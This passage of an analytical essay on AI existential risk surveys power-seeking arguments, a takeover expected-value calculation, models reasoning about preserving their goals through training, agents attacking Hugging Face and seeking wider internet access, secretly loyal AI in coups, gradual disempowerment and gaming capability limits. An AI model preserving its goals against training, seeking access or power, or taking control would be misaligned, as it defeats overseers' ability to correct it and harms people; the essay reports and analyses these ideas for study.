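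Gallow also finds that Sia would tend to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, though Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this. The last bias is towards actions that give her more choices later, which is why the robot tends to press the right button. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what she would choose afterwards. Staying alive might also leave more to chance if she is new and disruptive enough. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

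In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a similar method but finds more support for Bostrom's view. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as if it had died, by sitting idle. It can usually bring about other results too, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than death. Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. Sia could therefore treat being dead and sitting idle as different outcomes, and she might prefer being dead.

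Tarsney also proves that no ranking of situations by how much power they give can predict, for every pair, which one agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a quarter, leaving each of the others at one in twelve.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
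|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one it likes. Unless we know which kind an agent is, we can't say which option gives it more of the power it would want. Real choices often involve trade-offs like this, so instrumental convergence may predict less than its defenders hope.

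The difficulty mostly disappears if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected value, whether it was easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The prediction of power-seeking is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that could overpower everyone, and much weaker for one among many rivals in a world like today's.

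In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives reasons to doubt that a somewhat superhuman machine would have such a chance. She argues that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace concludes that we should not expect a machine slightly cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society.

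This argument makes an early takeover by a single system less likely. It is weaker against many AI systems that cooperate. Grace expects such systems to be very good at coordinating and at absorbing what people have written, but notes that they may lack money, legal rights and people's trust. Those disadvantages would matter less to a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, including persuasion and making money.

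Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that an agent seeking power must take it from others. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza would defer to whoever suggested a topping, each of them would have complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Goals with limits

How tempting power is also depends on how much a machine can achieve without it. Let V₀ be the value it expects if it leaves people in charge, V₁ the value if it tries to take control and succeeds, and V_F the value if it tries and fails. If p is the chance of success, trying is worthwhile by the machine's own standard when

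p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V_F > V₀

Suppose a machine wants to fill a hundred customer orders. It expects to fill 95 under human control, all 100 if it takes over the world, and none if it tries to take over and fails. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. Now suppose another machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It expects to make a million under human control, a trillion if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above one in a million.

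Seeking power would get in the way of many ordinary goals. Gallow gives the example of a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk. Similarly, Grace notes that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game acquiring resources to invest in better chess-playing. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train machines that do.

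Limits help most when they apply to time and effort as well as to the result. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check. If nothing else matters to it, even a tiny gain in certainty is worth having. A machine that stopped when it was 99 per cent sure, or after an hour, would lack this reason to keep checking.

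A limited goal doesn't remove the incentive to take control when success is nearly certain. A superintelligence with a 99 per cent chance of taking over would find it worthwhile even if its goal were only to fill a hundred orders, unless it also cared about what this would do to people. Developers would also have to get the machine to adopt the limit, and training that rewarded it for filling orders might leave it wanting to fill as many as possible. Some useful jobs are also open-ended, such as making a company more profitable every year.

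The coffee robot's goal is also limited. It has a reason to avoid being switched off only until the coffee arrives. That could still cause trouble if somebody needed to stop it before then, but moving away from a switch is a much smaller act than conquering the world.

### Systems that do not maximise

All these calculations assume that a machine compares its options by a consistent standard and takes the best one. Grace calls such a machine a *utility maximiser* and doubts that AI systems will come close to being one, because comparing options this way takes too much computation for any real system to do it perfectly. She expects what she calls *pseudo-agents*, which push towards a goal in many situations without taking every opportunity to achieve it.

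A thermostat is a very simple example of a machine with a goal. A more capable one might also open and close the windows. Something close to a maximiser might upgrade your house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks many useful machines could fall between these extremes. A robot might tidy a house by following many rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would usually leave the house tidy, but it would never search for surprising new ways to do so or try to become more single-minded.

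Grace also argues that businesses may not want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If a maximiser causes trouble whenever its goal is slightly wrong, its owners will notice this in small matters long before it can threaten the world. She imagines that an AI running Walmart would make plans and forecast sales but not manipulate everyone's brains to increase profits, because that isn't how it learned to behave.

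Some defenders reply that inconsistent agents have a reason to become consistent. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples might pay for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards maximising but questions how strong it is. Suppose the agent also values oranges as much as bananas, notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It still has the same circular preferences among apples, bananas and pears. She suspects that such repairs succeed more often than they fail, but she doesn't know.

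A stronger reply is that people will want machines to do tasks that fixed rules can't cover, which fits MIRI's view that long-term problem-solving requires goals. Grace's tidying robot can follow fixed rules because its designers know what a house is like. Nobody could write such rules for discovering a new drug or running a company through a crisis, because the system has to find solutions its designers never thought of. In a brief reply to Grace on Twitter, Nate Soares said that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter.

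The market has also moved away from one of the futures Grace described in 2022, in which people mostly wanted systems that turned one input into one output, such as a request into a picture. Developers now deliberately build agents that pursue tasks for long periods. These agents aren't necessarily maximisers, and they may still leave many opportunities unused. But a machine need not be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. People aren't perfect maximisers, and some still seek power. Grace remarks that humans already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming.

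### Models that reason about their own training

AI models now provide some direct evidence. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have found passages in this reasoning about how training might change the model. These passages are relevant to goal preservation, which is on Bostrom's list and is one of the biases Gallow found.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes how the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Sometimes the model considered what kind of agent to be in future situations. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, noticed this reasoning while reading records of ordinary tests. They had not tried to produce it, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

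GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well during training so that training would not change it. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, from the model's elaborate thinking about how to earn rewards. They urge developers who find such reasoning in their own models to disclose it publicly.

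OpenAI describes similar reasoning in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes went ahead after considering that possibility. There were also requests for an output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward. Requesting a negative reward shows reasoning about how training will shape the model, but not resistance to its developers.

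These cases weaken LeCun's claim that machines will not try to preserve themselves unless people build in the instinct, since nobody seems to have intended the models to reason this way. But the models may have learned the idea from the many things people have written about AI systems that protect their goals, rather than working it out from their own goals. The cases also concern only protecting goals, which falls far short of seeking power over people.

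The summer's attacks on Hugging Face are closer to the broader prediction. OpenAI's agents were working on test tasks that turned out to be impossible to complete legitimately. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attacks with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, said in a September interview that the agents did many things because they might be generally useful, such as working hard to get better internet access without a specific plan for how it would help. Some agents also gave up their own working environments to help others, which is hard to explain by a survival instinct but makes sense if survival was only a means to their goals.

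## Dangers from a superintelligence with the intended goals

A superintelligence with exactly the goals its makers intended would have no reason to resist its makers, but it would still give them, and anyone else who could use it, more power than any person or government has ever had. Some writers think this power alone could lead to catastrophe. Even proof that no machine would want to make paperclips or seek power for itself would not address their concern.

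### Nielsen's argument

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, asks why well-informed people disagree so strongly about superintelligence. He assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence that can act in the physical world. He argues that the danger comes from the power such machines confer, whether people or runaway machines use it.

Most discussion of the risk is about machines that escape control. Nielsen thinks this emphasis is a mistake, partly because people who are used to controlling their technology find such an escape hard to believe and so dismiss the whole risk. He mentions Steven Pinker's irritated response to the paperclip story, and notes that such critics can be quite sympathetic to other concerns about existential risk. Even if Pinker is right about paperclips, the formula's term for intended goals does not change.

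Nielsen claims that superintelligence could be an existential risk whether or not it gets out of control. Listeners often take him to mean that machines won't go rogue, or that he is worried only about misuse, but he denies both.

Deep knowledge serves both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the semiconductors without the knowledge that made the weapons possible. Nielsen expects that a machine that understands the world far better than people do would uncover much more knowledge of this kind.

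Nielsen grants that developers have had some success in training machines to refuse dangerous requests, but he doesn't expect the refusals to hold as the technology spreads. Armed forces and many of the people who publish open models are unlikely to accept a machine that withholds dangerous facts from them. Techniques for building a cautious model also make it cheaper to build a less cautious one. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a published model so that it helped with dangerous requests. A military system that answered every question its operators asked would have the goals its makers intended, however much harm the answers did.

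Nielsen adds that unrestricted machines are intrinsically easier to build, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while rules about safety depend on what a society currently agrees on. This is less convincing, because only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and they can keep those models private. For superintelligence to spread as he predicts, somebody would have to publish or steal a superintelligent model, or training one would have to become much cheaper. These things may well happen, but governments could make publication and theft much harder.

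### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Nick Bostrom named the possibility behind Nielsen's worry the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, a comparison that appears in the online summary *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back after drawing it.

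"By default" refers to the way the world works now, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make governments cooperate. People's motives vary so much that somebody would probably use almost any means of destruction available. A technology could also be ruinous without malice, if millions of people each did a little harm with it for ordinary reasons.

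Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is far short of extinction, and the survivors might well rebuild. Nielsen worries mostly about what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. But he also uses "existential risk" as shorthand for lesser catastrophes, so some of the risks he fears are not existential in the stricter sense.

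A simple calculation shows why access matters so much. Suppose that one person in ten million would use such a technology if they could, that each decides independently, and that defences stop a fraction d of attempts. If n people have access, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − [1 − (1 − d) / 10,000,000]^n

| People with access | No defence | Defences stop 99 per cent of attempts |
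|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

People are no more malicious in the bottom row than in the top row. Today only a few experts with expensive equipment could attempt anything like a recipe for ruin. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give everyone else the expertise.

Nielsen accepts that few people want to destroy the world but points out that many more want power over others, so it may not be enough for the authorities to watch only the first group. Colonial powers often destroyed indigenous societies out of indifference, because those societies were in the way. Competition between people who want power could push them to develop dangerous technologies that none of them would choose to use on everyone.

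In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that many people in technology say it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage, but he has yet to see a data series showing this trend. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that planning around unlikely extremes leads to poor policy.

Hanson's point about data is a good objection to the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker against Nielsen, whose prediction is about a technology that nobody has built yet. But this also means that Nielsen has no direct evidence, as he acknowledges. He describes corresponding at length with a friend who thinks the hypothesis extremely unlikely, and says neither could prove what they suspected. He compares the debate to early arguments about global warming, when the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions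 from different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

Bostrom thinks making a vulnerable world safe would require much stronger global governance and much stronger policing, able to stop harmful acts before they happen. Those powers would be dangerous in the wrong hands, especially if the people holding them had superintelligent machines to do the policing.

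### A small group with obedient machines

The summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd can't be certain that they will. Machines that always obeyed would remove this obstacle.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human supporters. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later act on the builder's orders. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for themselves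 and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody could stop them.

All three depend on machines that do what somebody intended. A secretly loyal robot has the goals one of its makers gave it, but everyone else who helped build it would call it misaligned. So the usual test of whether a system has the intended goals doesn't specify whose intentions count.

Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which need not be a full superintelligence. A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the group gained control of the whole world, or enough of it that nobody else could resist, and kept it permanently. Many dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's support. Obedient machines would prevent the army from changing sides and might carry out a dead ruler's instructions indefinitely,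 but foreign rivals might have equally capable machines.

In an online discussion of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter remarked that a successful coup would be encouraging evidence about alignment, since the machines would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked. The same commenter thought that attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned machines to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust their systems with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. So the danger of people misusing obedient machines is hard to separate in practice from the danger of misaligned machines.

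### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding human influence over the economy, culture and government. The mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. Large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas.
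2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. Any company or country that declines to use it risks falling behind those that do.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose ways of influencing them. A strike achieves little if machines do the work, and a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to fear angry taxpayers.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Automated companies can spend their wealth on influencing the law, governments can use AI to shape public opinion, and people who might have objected have fewer ways to make themselves heard.
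5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if nearly all of them want to.

Each machine might do exactly what its owner asks at every step, and the combined result might still be one that no one asked for. For example, a company might tell its AI to cut costs while a ministry tells its AI to process claims faster, and both might get what they wanted.

People might not object until late. Suppose, for example, that AI makes the economy grow quickly while wages fall as a share of income.

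| How much work AI does | Total income | Share paid as wages | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Most routine work | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Most work | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Nearly all work | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |

Wages rise by half before they fall, and by the time they return to their original level, people do only a small part of the work. Workers' importance to the economy falls the whole time. If workers wait to complain until their pay drops below its original level, they will already have lost most of their bargaining power.

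The other income goes to the owners, who are also people. If ownership were widespread, or if governments taxed the owners and shared out the money, people could lose their jobs and still live well. This is an important reply to the most alarming version, in which AI displaces people from every paid job and they can't afford what they need to survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out that version as a flowchart. It therefore discusses safeguards in how societies integrate AI and in whether people's basic needs are met, as well as in the AI systems.

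Payments from the state would secure people's income more reliably than their influence. People would depend on institutions that no longer needed anything from them. Governments funded by oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway's is not, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. That suggests such institutions can survive a change in their source of revenue, at least while people still run them.

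*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in two scenarios of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. According to the paper, such accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because building AI takes factories, electricity, customers and political consent, which a society in serious trouble might fail to provide. Voters who were losing their jobs might also demand a halt while they still had the power to get one. Competition between countries is the best reason to expect progress to continue anyway, since a country that stopped alone would fear being overtaken.

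Even if the whole process happened, whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how it ended. People who remained comfortable and well treated after losing their influence over the world might not consider it one. But their loss of influence would be permanent, and nothing would guarantee that the good treatment continued.

### Whether people could keep up

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that people will deal with these problems as they arise. For example, after scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. Asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change were harder to deal with, but Nielsen thinks that for each such case there are thousands in which existing institutions largely overcame the early problems. He expects this approach to keep working well in the short term.

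Adaptation works only if dangers develop slowly enough for institutions to respond. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, has a good reason to worry less about dangers developing too fast, even if machines eventually become as capable as Nielsen assumes. Adaptation is a weaker reply to gradual disempowerment, because the institutions that would have to adapt would themselves be losing touch with people.

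Defences would improve as well. In the table of access to a dangerous technology, stopping 99 per cent of attempts cancels out a hundredfold increase in the number of people able to make them. Nielsen answers that some simple attacks are very difficult to defend against, and that attack and defence need not be evenly matched. But attack need not have the advantage. In computer security, a system that can find a flaw for an attacker can also help the owner find and repair it. The balance probably differs between technologies, which is worrying for the reason Nielsen gives: good defences against nine of them would not protect against a tenth.

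Some people at AI companies think the answer is to share AI widely. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one "where power is broadly distributed", so that more of the world can help make society resilient. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presents the concentration of power in a few hands as one of two possible futures. If many groups had comparable machines, they could resist a would-be dictator together.

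But sharing a superintelligence with everyone would also move the world from the top row of that table to the bottom, and it might not even prevent coups. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model will reach competitors and eventually open models. It would then take fewer people to cause serious political disruption, and a small group might only need to choose the right moment. Forethought recommends a middle course in which AI projects share their best systems with several institutions that can check one another. This would protect against a coup without giving dangerous abilities to a hundred million people, but the institutions would have to stay independent.

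Aligned machines could also monitor other AI systems, search them for secret loyalties, check whether countries were keeping their agreements and warn voters where a policy was leading. Nielsen's argument tends to leave out these uses of alignment. They do not remove the danger of a coup, however, because whoever controlled the monitoring machines would gain power from them.

Nielsen thinks that alignment research will ultimately be counterproductive if the main danger is the knowledge itself, because it makes superintelligence easier to develop and sell without stopping the spread of dangerous technologies. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous a superintelligence with the intended goals would be. In the earlier worked example, its chance of causing a catastrophe was 0.1, and the total chance of catastrophe was 0.13. Research that ruled out bad goals would lower the total to 0.1 even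 if it also made superintelligence certain to arrive. If the chance of catastrophe with the intended goals were 0.3 instead, the total would start at 0.19. Research that ruled out bad goals would then increase the total if it raised the chance of superintelligence from 0.5 to more than about 0.63.

### Superintelligence or technology in general?

A sceptic might say that Nielsen's fear is really of scientific ingenuity and has little to do with superintelligence, and Nielsen agrees. A recipe for ruin would be dangerous whoever discovered it, and human scientists might find one without any help. Superintelligence matters because it could quickly find what people might take centuries to find, or never find, and because it would let people with little skill use the result. Anyone who could build one mind better than the best human scientists could also run a million copies of it, each a thousand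 times faster.

This answer is a problem for people who want to prevent superintelligence in particular. Many specialised research systems might make the same discoveries, as might ordinary science given enough time. The coups Forethought describes need machines that excel in only a few fields, and gradual disempowerment could happen without any single transformative advance. Even if someone showed convincingly that superintelligence will never arrive, all of these dangers would remain, though they would be less severe or more distant.

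Nielsen also rejects proposals to keep up with machines by enhancing human brains through implants or genetic engineering, because smarter people could find a recipe for ruin too.

One danger seems to come from superintelligence itself. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." A perfectly aligned machine would presumably let people control it, but people who couldn't follow its plans couldn't confirm that it was aligned, and they might not notice when they had given it a foolish instruction. They could still approve its plans, but without understanding them. This danger grows with the gap in understanding between people and the machine, so improving the machine's goals can't fully remove it.

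### Remedies aimed at goals

The right response depends on which of these dangers people have in mind. OpenAI works on goals through its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

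The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is meant to avoid two mistakes. One is for a model to follow instructions only literally, which is least useful where people failed to foresee something, as in the old stories about wishes. The other is for it to act on its own theory of people's deeper wishes, or of how society ought to develop, and so replace human judgement with its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up this position as a duty to warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. He welcomed a new section with instructions for models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down.

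A model that adopted these values would refuse to help with a recipe for ruin, and might refuse to help with a coup. But the Model Spec covers only OpenAI's models. It also doesn't protect against anyone inside the company who could secretly change what a model learns, so Forethought wants developers to audit their systems for hidden loyalties. Faithful models would do even less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because if a company asked one to automate its accounts department, being faithful to human intent would usually mean doing it well.

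### Remedies aimed at capability

A ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on anyone giving a machine the right goals. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in its headline that the bill "would criminalize today's AI". That problem arises because the bill covers precursor traits, but a ban that applied only once a machine was undoubtedly superintelligent would come too late for anyone who thinks such a machine could not be controlled.

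In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise over time. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that didn't.

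They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Limiting the gap between people and machines makes sense if the worry is that people won't understand their machines, but it is a poor target if Nielsen is right. As people became cleverer, the limits would allow cleverer machines, and together they would be more likely to discover something ruinous. The limits also wouldn't prevent a coup by a group with sole access to machines just below them. Gradual disempowerment might need only cheap machines about as capable as the workers they replace.

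### Kaplan's objections to the yardstick

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier as a measure that developers could share. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N words, or pieces of words, it is

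perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it, and L is the *loss*. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a limit would forbid developers from going below a set value.

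Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

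A perplexity limit misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, but it doesn't count towards the measured loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the same pattern in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity despite coming out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from something other than lower perplexity, and a perplexity limit set in 2023 might have allowed all of that progress.

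Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite, so it would look very weak and satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether adopting a different training method counts as cheating.

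Kaplan also objected that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that went wrong in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment. A remedy aimed at capability could therefore make the machines' goals worse. Lorica reports that Kaplan also wrote that developers could use the delay to look for better training methods, which he saw as a further problem.

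Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this but still want companies to adopt the limit. They think extra time is valuable even if temporary, and that developers could extend an imperfect standard to cover other kinds of training. Their main worry is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit later broke down, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could jump quickly to the level they would have reached without the limit. They would therefore prefer to limit progress in training methods too. Pachocki had named advances outside pretraining as a challenge for his proposal and suggested using perplexity alongside other measurements.

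Developers can also slow down without an agreed measure of intelligence. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Better alignment would help only against bad goals, but a thief could do harm with a model that had the goals Anthropic intended.

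## Where critics and defenders place their disagreement

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander disagree about how much people should fear AI. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has been sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate.

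Pinker declined a formal debate, complaining in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published on 26 September, that such debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward whoever has the best put-downs. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. If he were right only about that example, the risk would barely change, but he also attacks the idea of superintelligence in the letter.

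### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence have an underdeveloped idea of intelligence. He says they treat it as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

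Pinker's research helps explain this view. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a sympathetic blog post about an earlier round of the argument, mentions his work on the mechanisms people use for regular and irregular verbs. After years of studying how the mind forms the past tense, he may well be impatient with talk of intelligence in general.

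The claim that intelligence is not one quantity is an objection to the arrival of superintelligence, because if it is right, there may be nothing for a machine to have vastly more of. The claim that no machine could know everything is true, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require omniscience. The claim about experiments bears on danger as well as arrival, because a machine that had to wait for laboratory results would take longer to develop a weapon, giving people more time to notice. None of these claims concerns the machine's goals, so accepting them all gives no additional reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind.

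Whether intelligence is one quantity affects how soon a machine could have all the abilities required to be dangerous. Suppose that taking over the world requires five abilities: hacking, persuasion, engineering, military planning and making money. AI has a 0.5 chance, let's say, of surpassing the best people at each of them by a certain date. If the abilities are unrelated, the chance that AI surpasses the best people at all five by then is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. If all five depend on one underlying ability, the chance is 0.5. Developers could still work on unrelated abilities one at a time, so Pinker's view would be a better reason to expect a delay than to expect safety.

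In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to think this will happen just before human level.

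Alexander also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 both joined a long argument about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one blunder, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put two there and then added another. Alexander expected later models to get this right and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did so easily. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem.

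This record is strong evidence against Pinker's forecasts but weaker evidence against his view of what intelligence is, since separate skills could also improve one after another.

Alexander's evidence against that view comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor called *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. He adds that the AI models best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

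In an email discussion with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that *g* might be misleading people here. Hanania thinks the usual objections to *g* are ridiculous, but he wondered whether arguing about it had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale running across species and from living things to machines. In his letter, Alexander deliberately puts animals and AI models on such a scale.

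AI models' abilities can rise together without a single underlying ability, because each generation has generally had more computing power and training data than the last, and both help with nearly everything. Alexander's argument depends only on the abilities rising together, so this explanation is compatible with it. The pattern is less informative about abilities that depend on results from the physical world, which are the subject of Pinker's point about experiments. MIRI also grants that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but doesn't expect the delay to save anyone.

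Pinker answered at length on 23 November. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, he again described intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins's Rand agrees and asks what Alexander's machine is supposed to be smarter *at*. The answer, by the usual definition of superintelligence, is nearly all cognitive work. Pinker and Alexander do disagree about whether one machine could be that good at so many things, but they don't have to settle what intelligence is to debate that.

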